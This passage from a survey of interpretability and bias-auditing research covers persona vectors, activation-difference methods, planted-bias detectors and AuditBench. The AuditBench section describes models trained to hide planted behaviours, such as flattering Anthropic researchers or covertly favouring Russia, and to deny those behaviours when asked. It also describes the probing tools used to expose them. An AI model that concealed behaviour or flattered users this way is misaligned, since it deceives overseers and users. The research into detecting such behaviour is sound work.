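| The 10 from the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |
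| The other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |

The ten token-level features accounted for most of SHIFT's effect. An even simpler method, which needs no sparse autoencoder, is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and train a new probe on the same biased data. This probe reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% on the worst group, but it used layer 1, whereas the original used layer 4. At layer 4, deleting words gave 86.5%, slightly less than SHIFT achieved even before retraining. The comparison shows that this task does not require SHIFT, but it does not show that the two methods are equivalent.

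In a reply, a commenter accepts the main criticism but says the experiment did show that SHIFT works as intended, because switching the features off removed enough information to change what the classifier relied on. The commenter agrees that it did not show SHIFT is better than simpler methods. If SHIFT is only a roundabout way of deleting gendered words, it should fail wherever deleting words fails. The commenter sees very weak evidence against that explanation in the results for the other 45 features, and proposes comparing the methods on other tasks, such as product reviews.

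The reply also points out that a person going through SHIFT's top features may notice a shortcut that nobody suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing in advance which ones to delete. The biographies could not test this advantage, because everyone involved knew that gender was the shortcut. The anonymised résumés in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study would be a harder case. The models in that study favoured graduates of historically Black colleges, and someone who deleted only names and pronouns would have missed the college names.

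### Practitioners debugging an image model

SHIFT depends on a person's judgement. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed how people use such tools. They interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never steered a model, while each debugged two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the first fault, a word written across a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the prediction towards a lower-status job.

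Participants first saw a list of sparse autoencoder features (called components in the study) ranked by their contribution to the prediction, with labels and example images. They could then use a slider to multiply each feature's strength by any value from 0 to 2.

Seven of the eight participants mainly switched suspicious components off, and only two tried turning useful ones up. All eight corrected both faults, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the written word and 1.5 for the gender bias. Participants may have preferred switching components off because the interface put those that supported the wrong answer at the top.

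The perfect success rate is weak evidence of how people would do on harder cases, because the screen showed the correct label and both faults were visible in the picture. One participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without ever working out what was wrong or which component caused it. Someone who can keep moving sliders until the right label appears may therefore correct the prediction while misdiagnosing the fault.

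Three participants worried that correcting one image would not carry over to others, and three worried that changing one component would affect the rest. One of them suggested displaying a global score next to the sliders, so that users could weigh a local fix against its wider side effects. These side effects matter particularly for the gender bias. Switching off a component for "woman" may correct the predicted job in one photograph, but CLIP also needs that information to match pictures with captions about women.

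Labarta and colleagues report that six participants came to base their trust on how the model responded to the sliders rather than on how plausible the explanations sounded. Everyone used the sliders second, so part of this change could be due to growing familiarity with the task.

### Are single neurons already readable?

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed unreadable. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP, and it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract more readable features from a one-layer model whose typical neuron had no recognisable meaning. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones.

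Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field misread the evidence that single neurons mix several meanings. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures look to him like one meaning that developed during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

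Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. The same *Media Monitor* summary quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

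More systematic evidence supports part of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the test fairly easy. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

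inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 and 21.5% in the largest), but about twenty times as many for each token. A larger model may therefore have readable neurons and still be harder to understand or edit, because so many of them act at once.

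*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, when it activates for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it activates for the author of the fourth Gospel.

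### Choosing where to edit

Switching off a neuron is mathematically like switching off a feature, since both subtract a fixed vector multiplied by a strength. But a neuron can be switched off without an extra network, whose imperfect copy of the model's activity would leave a remainder where information can survive. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives another reason to prefer neurons. She expects models to squeeze many overlapping features into the residual stream, which every layer shares, but not into MLP neurons, where the interference would do too much harm. If she is right, editing a direction in the stream is more likely to disturb other concepts than editing a neuron. Her argument rests mainly on theory and small artificial models.

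But a neuron with one clear meaning can still be a bad place to edit. Switching off the "John" neuron to change an answer about the Gospel could also change the answer about the password tool. A neuron that adds "she" might do so after "nurse", where it reflects a stereotype, and after "my sister", where it is correct. Removing the stereotype requires separating these two uses, and evidence that neurons are readable doesn't show that different neurons handle them. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and the same may be true of removing a bias.

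In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who has labelled examples of a known bias may therefore detect it better with a probe, while neurons and sparse features are more useful when there are no labels. Researchers could choose between neurons and features for removing a stereotype by repeating Shan and Mueller's tests on names and occupations with both, selecting each neuron or feature by its effect on the model's answer.

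Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team prioritises monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that the models do not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Tracing a cause often means finding out which stage of training introduced it, which researchers cannot do with a dictionary of features from the finished model.

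## Studies that follow a model through training and fine-tuning

To find when a bias appeared, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Most developers release only the finished model, so much of the evidence comes from small models that researchers trained themselves and from OLMo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI releases with checkpoints and training data.

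### When gender becomes readable

*The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of this kind. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, for 40 passes through about 90 million words of Wikipedia. At each checkpoint they trained a linear probe to tell female words from male ones by their embeddings. The probe's accuracy reached about 85% after the first pass and 93% after the third.

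The information also became more concentrated. By about the fourth pass, a probe that used just one entry of the embedding was around 90% accurate. During the first third of the first pass, though, the most informative entry kept changing, and none of these early entries was the final one, so an edit to any of them would soon have targeted the wrong entry.

The model learned gender associations for different occupations at different times. It associated "nurse" with women earlier than "receptionist", perhaps because "nurse" appeared 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66 times. At first, word frequency was the best predictor of an occupation's bias. Later, the bias correlated at about 0.4 with the real share of women and men in the job.

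Van der Wal and colleagues then removed gender from the embeddings by iterative nullspace projection. To measure the remaining bias, they tested whether the model still treated a sentence about a nurse, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a woman than to one about a man. The fully trained model was more biased than the model after one pass through the training data, but the edit worked much better on it, reducing the average bias to just above 0.01. Up to three projections did little harm to the model's predictions. A single projection reduced the embeddings' female associations but increased their male ones, because the dominant entry mostly encoded femaleness.

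They suggest that large modern models have passed through these phases for gender, since gendered words are so common. A bias that depends on rarer words might still be forming when training ends, and would then be harder to remove cleanly. Transformers may not concentrate gender in one entry, however. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) followed a Dutch version of BERT through training and found gender spread over many entries. A probe's accuracy on that model rose from 50% to over 68% in two passes and levelled off after about twenty.

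### Persona vectors in early checkpoints

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, in work connected with Anthropic. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy, that researchers can compute from a plain-language description of the trait. They prompt the model to show the trait and, separately, to show its opposite, and a second model grades the answers. They keep the answers that clearly fit the prompt and compute the vector as a difference of means, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's.

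In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed persona vectors at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably follow instructions, so they gave it descriptions of a character called Alex to continue. They used 100 answers per trait at each checkpoint. They then added each vector during generation and measured how much the trait increased in the text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

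Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, the first stage of training. They may have existed even earlier, but the method cannot find them until the model writes coherent sentences. Humour developed much later than the other traits and had barely emerged by the end.

Vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, which suggests that the later training stages mostly adjust how strongly a trait shows rather than build a new representation of it. OLMo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The sycophancy vector lost much of its effect at the DPO stage.

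The steering effects are modest on average. In a comparison of ways to compute the evil vector, the best pairing of method and test text raised the score from about 1.5 to 13 in one case and from about 1.3 to 27 in another. The standard deviations were 26 to 35 points, so steering probably changed some answers a great deal and many others only a little. Results for impoliteness and sycophancy were similar on a second model, Apertus 8B. But evil vectors taken from Apertus before it had trained on 13 trillion of its roughly 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

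The vectors also kept changing direction, and the cosine similarity between the earliest usable vector and the final one was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero, so 0.3 is far from chance, but it corresponds to an angle of over 70 degrees. Some of that angle may be noise, since early checkpoints produced fewer usable answers to average. It also partly reflects a change in the trait itself, because the sycophantic answers from OLMo 3 became less evasive over pretraining, so vectors computed at different times represented somewhat different mixtures of behaviour.

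### Occupational stereotypes after each stage

Persona vectors describe general traits. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied a social bias in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* by comparing the outputs of OLMo 3 7B at the same stages. They asked for short stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender, then used another model to classify the character's gender in each of the 9,600 stories.

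The odds that the character was a woman rose after every stage, to 2.31 times the pretrained model's odds after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after the final stage. An occupation that started with women in half of its stories would therefore end with women in 76%, and one that started at 2% would end at 6%. Carpenters and mechanics remained mostly men, and nurses and secretaries mostly women. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the pretrained model's stories already had a larger share of women than the US workforce does, and later training widened the difference.

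Part of the increase after the first stage could come from the prompt, because the pretrained model received a first-person text to continue, while the later versions received an instruction to write a story. The later versions shared a prompt, but the uncertainty ranges around their three odds ratios overlap heavily. The statistical model also assumes the same odds ratio for every occupation, so it cannot be used to test whether training narrowed the differences between occupations.

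Gadhia and colleagues also looked for a cause in the roughly 2.1 million examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men, so simple counts do not explain the shift towards women. An auditor with only the training data could easily have predicted a shift towards men.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, changed a model's weights to reduce stereotypical bias and found that the same changes also reduced it in other variants of the model. They take this as confirmation that biases become entrenched in pretraining and survive fine-tuning. The result is consistent with that, but a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay very close to those it started from, so many kinds of weight change might transfer in the same way.

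### Less awareness of race and more bias

Later training can also make a bias worse while scores on the usual tests improve. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training, the stages meant to make a model helpful and harmless. In the explicit test, the model rated its agreement with statements such as that black is related to "revolver". In the implicit test, it paired "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", much as in Bai and colleagues' word test.

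| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit test, biased answers | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit test, "black" paired with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with first names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's score on the implicit test fell from above neutral to 38.5%, slightly below it. They suspected that the model was reading "black" and "white" as colours unless the context made race obvious.

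They tested this by patching activations in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They gave the model the question "What does [MASK] refer to?" with the options race and color, and replaced the activation at the blank with the one for "black" or "white" from the word test. They subtracted the change in the probability of "race" from the change in the probability of "color". In the aligned model, the result for "black" and "white" was 0.188, almost the same as for prompts plainly about colours (0.189). Before alignment, it was close to zero (−0.022). For first names, the aligned model's result was −0.345, so it could represent race when the text made it clear.

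Sun and colleagues next strengthened the aligned 8B model's representation of race. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the implicit score from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the edit worked best in early layers. Fine-tuning on 431 examples in which the words referred to race lowered the implicit score to 42.4%. When they fine-tuned only the first 20 layers, the bias score on BBQ also fell, from 46.5% to 26.4%.

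They argue that alignment taught the model to avoid racial stereotypes, but that the model applies this caution only when it represents race. The patching results support the claim about representation. The evidence for the claim about caution is weaker, because nobody measured the supposed safeguard directly. The aligned 8B model, which is the one they looked inside, also gave biased answers on 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it did not have the combination of low explicit and high implicit bias that they set out to explain. Many of the fine-tuning examples described discrimination, so the model may have learned to be careful with such questions in general.

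The implicit score may also not measure racial bias when the model reads the words as colours, since many English phrases use black to mean gloomy or sinister. The researchers count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but a score based on it is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a Black applicant.

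In Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, removing race from the activations narrowed the gaps between groups, whereas here adding race reduced the bias. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the hiring study, the names on the résumés conveyed race and race changed the decision, so removing it removed the cause of the gaps. In the word test, the model made the negative pairings when it was not treating the words as racial. An auditor who took a weaker racial signal after alignment as a sign of less bias would therefore have been wrong about the word test.

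### Watching and limiting a shift during fine-tuning

A persona vector $v$ gives developers a way to watch for a known trait while they fine-tune a model. They run the same prompts through the model before and after, and measure how far the average activation has moved along the vector:

$$\text{shift} = (\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A positive shift for the sycophancy vector is a warning that the model may now flatter more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list monitoring for such shifts and filtering training data among the uses of persona vectors. To filter data, developers compare the training answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers lie further along the vector, training on them will probably push the model in that direction. Reading each training answer takes one run through the model, but the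 model must also write its own answers for the comparison, which is slower.

Once a model has learned the trait, developers can subtract the vector whenever the model runs, although this leaves the cause in the weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests this subtraction as a possible repair for unwanted shifts from fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait. Counterintuitively, they did this by adding the trait's vector to the model's activations throughout training. Suppose the training answers fit a model whose activations lie two units further along the sycophancy direction. Ordinary training would adjust the weights to produce that shift. If developers add the two units themselves, training should change the weights less in that way. When training ends, the developers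 stop adding the vector, and the model should return to roughly its old level of sycophancy while keeping the other things it learned. However, it may also fail to learn something useful that lies along the same direction, such as agreeing with users who are right.

All of these uses require someone to name the trait first.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) dropped that requirement in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. With their method, the Activation Difference Lens, they keep the whole difference in activations between the two versions of a model and try to interpret it. The method needs both sets of weights but none of the fine-tuning data.

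They began by running 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through the model before and after fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they subtracted the earlier activation from the later one for each of the first five tokens, and averaged over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{before}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ texts and $j$ is the token position. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, and their topics are rarely recognisable from the first few tokens, so whatever remains in the average is something fine-tuning added regardless of the input.

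They read the difference by inserting it into a short prompt that demonstrates repeating a word and recording which words the model produced at the end. They amplified it by adding a multiple of it to every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 everyday requests, using the largest multiple at which the text stayed coherent. One of their models had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The words read from its difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when they amplified the difference, the model's joke about a barista and a physicist became something about a cozy cat coffee.

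They tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat model. GPT-5 acted as the investigator. It received the words and the amplified answers, could send a few prompts to both versions of the model, and then had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5:

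| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 was easy to reach. For the models with false facts about baking, it required only recognising that the topic was baking. The method was therefore very good at finding the general subject of the training, but it found most of the details less than a third of the time. It still did far better than questioning the models ten times as much.

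Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, so they do not treat this result as a reason for confidence. When every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. To test this, they restored the original model's values along the direction of the difference. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning texts in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them.

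Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. One ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts, the investigators' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less firmly when the data was mixed, which explains part of the weaker trace there. Broad fine-tuning, the kind used to produce chat models, left little or no readable trace. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models are poor substitutes for models that acquired a behaviour in the normal way, and that a tool's success on them may be weak evidence of how it would perform in practice.

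The average is also likely to miss a conditional bias. If fine-tuning changes an activation only on job applications with a woman's name, almost none of the 10,000 web pages would show the change, and the average would be close to zero. Running the same subtraction on job applications might reveal the bias, but someone would first have to suspect that hiring matters.

### Biases that form during a conversation

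A model can also acquire a bias after all training has ended. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled one job by choosing among four applicants from invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, then learned whether the hire had worked out. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job, so the groups did not differ.

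The jobs came in four types, such as high-status caring jobs (doctors) and low-status ones (janitors). To measure segregation, the researchers calculated how unevenly each group was spread over the types:

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g} H(p_g), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_g$ gives the share of group $g$'s hires in each job type $k$. The index is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly across all job types, 1 if they are split evenly between two types, and 2 if they are all in one type. Random hiring gives about 0.25, because 40 random hires rarely spread out perfectly evenly.

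Segregation averaged 0.84 among human players and 1.39 among the leading models of the time, and reached 1.83 for OpenAI's o3. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors, although such models usually do better on standard bias tests. Wu and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. After a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model hires another Tufa for the next similar job, so it gets no evidence that a Weki would have done equally well.

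If the bias comes from chance events within a game, different games should produce different pairings of group and job. The variation in pairings between games averaged 0.52, close to the human 0.47. It would be 0.75 with complete segregation and random pairings. Claude Sonnet 4, when it answered without written reasoning, had a segregation index of 1.79 but a variation of only 0.30, so it must often have sent the same group to the same type of job. Some of its preference probably came from the invented names or from the fixed order in which the prompt listed them. For most other models, there is better evidence that the bias formed during the games.

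The models also had little reason to explore in the game, since any policy would have produced about 36 successes in 40 rounds. When the chance of success was 10%, most models segregated less. In the original game, asking them to reason first helped only slightly, as did raising the randomness of their answers. A bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same type of job, worked best. With the bonus, nearly every model except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would. This shows that the models respond to incentives, but they may still draw conclusions about a group from a few results. Where applicants differ, the bonus could also lower the number of successful hires.

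The weights do not change during such a game, so comparing checkpoints would not reveal the bias. The bias exists only in the model's response to the record of earlier rounds, and it lasts only as long as the system keeps that record. A probe might find it in the activations during the game, but Wu and colleagues tested only outputs. Standard audits that use one prompt at a time would miss it.

### Reusing a probe or vector after an update

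Developers update models often, and refitting every tool after each update takes effort. Whether a tool fitted to an earlier version still works depends on what changed in the model and what the tool is for.

The mildest case is a constant offset, like the one Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning. Suppose a probe on the invented résumés from the first section subtracts the first entry of each activation from the second and predicts "woman" if the result is positive. The men score −2 and the women 2. If an update subtracts 3 from the first entry of every activation, the men score 1 and the women 5, so the probe labels everybody a woman. Its AUC is still perfect because every woman still scores above every man, so an auditor who checked only the AUC would miss the problem. Projecting out the old direction would still close the gap between men and women. An affine edit would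 too, but it would move every applicant to an outdated midpoint, which could change how many people the model accepts.

A rotation weakens erasure more than steering. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the old direction and the new one, both of length 1. Adding the old vector moves an activation by $c$ along the new direction for every unit added. Projecting out the old vector leaves a share $1 - c^2$ of the gap along the new direction. With $c = 0.3$, as for the earliest persona vectors, steering keeps 30% of its intended effect, and a larger dose could make up for the loss, though it would also push activations further in unrelated directions. Erasure would leave 91% of the gap, and repeating it with the same vector would remove nothing more. Removing 90% of the gap requires a similarity of about 0.95. The finding that early vectors still steer a finished model is therefore not evidence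 that an early direction could erase a bias from it.

An update can also change which inputs activate a concept. After alignment, Llama 3 still represented race when given first names, but much less when given the words "black" and "white". A race probe tested only on names would have looked reliable. Prama and colleagues found that circuits also changed when they fine-tuned models on Shakespeare.

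*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the usual method failed to extract a trait direction from one model, transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model recovered it. The paper leaves open whether such results hold across models and survive further fine-tuning.

If the counterfactual pairs already exist, refitting a difference of means takes only one run through the new model for each text. The auditor can then compare the old and new directions, and can estimate how much of the disagreement is noise by fitting two vectors on separate halves of the pairs in the same version of the model. A direction that has hardly moved still needs a new test of its effect on the model's decisions, because training can change how strongly the later layers respond to it. In OLMo 3, sycophancy vectors from the same early checkpoints had less effect on the model after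 DPO than before.

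## Tests on models with planted biases

Nobody knows how many biases an ordinary model has, so researchers can't count the ones a tool misses. Instead, they plant a bias by deliberately training it into a model, then test whether a tool, or a person using the tool, can find it. They can also run the tool on a model without the planted bias and count the false alarms.

### Planted signals in image classifiers

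In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in networks that classify X-rays and dog photographs. In one dataset, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so a network could predict that age group from the tag alone. For other networks, the planted signal was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on a signal, the researchers added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They called the network biased if it moved more than 85% of these images to the class associated with the signal, and normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal.

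The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, and influence rankings list the training images that most affected the prediction.

On hand X-rays with the tag, the biased networks' heat maps resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 (1 means identical). But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, also resembled this ideal map (0.46 to 0.61), so a user could easily mistake a normal network for a biased one. The heat maps and concept scores did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for blur directly.

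Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without it. On these, the maps from biased and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75 for one heat-map method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the tag. The lower values are harder to interpret than the researchers suggest, because their own rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as only weak similarity, but maps from two normal networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from biased and normal networks, and argues that some methods may detect unknown signals after all.

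The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible false signals and told the others nothing. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
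| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject the biased model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered its rating from 4 to 3, which is not low enough to stop anyone from using the model.

### Detecting bias from activations and weights

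Heat maps need a person to interpret them. In *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection*, Serna, Morales and Fierrez (2026) instead built three automatic detectors and tested them on more than 127,000 small image networks. Some of these networks classified faces by gender after training on uneven mixtures of ethnic groups. Others recognised handwritten digits after training on data in which colour correlated with the digit to varying degrees.

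The first detector, SpaceBias, works on the activations just before the final layer. It describes how each image's activation relates to its neighbours, then tests whether these relationships differ between groups.

The second, ActivationBias, relies on an observation from Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020), in *InsideBias*: groups that were rare in the training data produce weaker activations in the last layers. The 2020 method averages each filter's activation over the image and takes the strongest filter's value, $\lambda$. It then compares the groups $k$ by the ratio

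$$\Lambda = \frac{\min_k \lambda_k}{\max_k \lambda_k}.$$

A value of 1 means all groups activate the layer equally, and a value below a chosen threshold marks the network as biased. The method needed only 15 face images in the original experiments. ActivationBias replaces the threshold with a statistical test.

The third, WeightBias, is a second network trained to recognise bias from the weights of other networks, so it needs no images once it has been built. Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues (2021), in *IFBiD*, trained an earlier version on 30,000 gender classifiers, each trained on faces from only one of three ethnic groups. It correctly identified the group for 83% of 6,000 new classifiers, compared with 33% for guessing. The activation method identified 86% of the classifiers trained on Black faces, 23% of those trained on Asian faces and 3% of those trained on White faces, for an average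 of 37%, only slightly better than guessing.

None of those gender classifiers had balanced training data, so the 83% measures how well the detector distinguishes one bias from another and can't be used to estimate its false-alarm rate. The 2021 digit experiments came closer to measuring detection. The detector separated strongly biased networks from weakly biased ones with over 99% accuracy, and sorted networks into four levels of bias with about 70% accuracy.

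The 2026 study varied the strength of the bias more widely and found that detection became less reliable as the training data approached balance. An online listing of results from Serna and colleagues' digit experiments gives figures for an unnamed detector. The detector found every biased network when one colour made up at least 80% of the relevant training images, and 86% of them when the share was 60%. It wrongly flagged 5% of the balanced networks. If a tenth of audited networks had the 60% bias and the rest were balanced, about a third of the flags would be false.

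WeightBias would be hard to apply to a large language model. The 2021 detector works only on networks with exactly the same architecture as those it was trained on, and training 30,000 large language models to build one is not feasible.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison of tools on language models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. This is a bias in the strict sense because it depends on an attribute of the input. Another version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third is sceptical of proposed AI laws. A few behaviours, such as constant flattery, are more general habits.

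The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, half of them more thoroughly than the rest. This produced four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

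An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and then made ten predictions about what was hidden. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. The scoring didn't penalize wrong predictions, so the success rate doesn't measure false alarms, although someone would have to check all ten predictions in a real audit.

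The agent could always chat with the model and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. Four were black-box tools:

- Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message.
- Text completion has the model continue plain text outside the chat format.
- Petri, an automated auditor, supplies summaries of conversations it has already held with the model.

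Three more set-ups used scaffolded versions of the first three tools, in which another language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (which describe activations in words) and the logit lens (which converts middle-layer activations directly into predicted words).

The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set-up:

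| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped only on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained less thoroughly against admitting it. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, success stayed at about 34%. On the more thoroughly trained models, the average success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

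Part of the gain may come from tuning. While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues tested them on 12 of the 56 models, all from the less thoroughly trained half, and the final results include these 12. The study's main example of a white-box success is one of the 12, a model sceptical of AI laws. Chat alone exposed this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. The count rose to 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, but two of the scaffolded black-box tools reached 15.

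The best black-box result also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when asked to continue some text. Training data would rarely describe a hiring bias that arose naturally, so the 58% is probably a poor guide to how well text completion would find one.

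On the less thoroughly trained models, user sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, whichever method was used to plant it. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. None of the white-box tools helped expose this behaviour.

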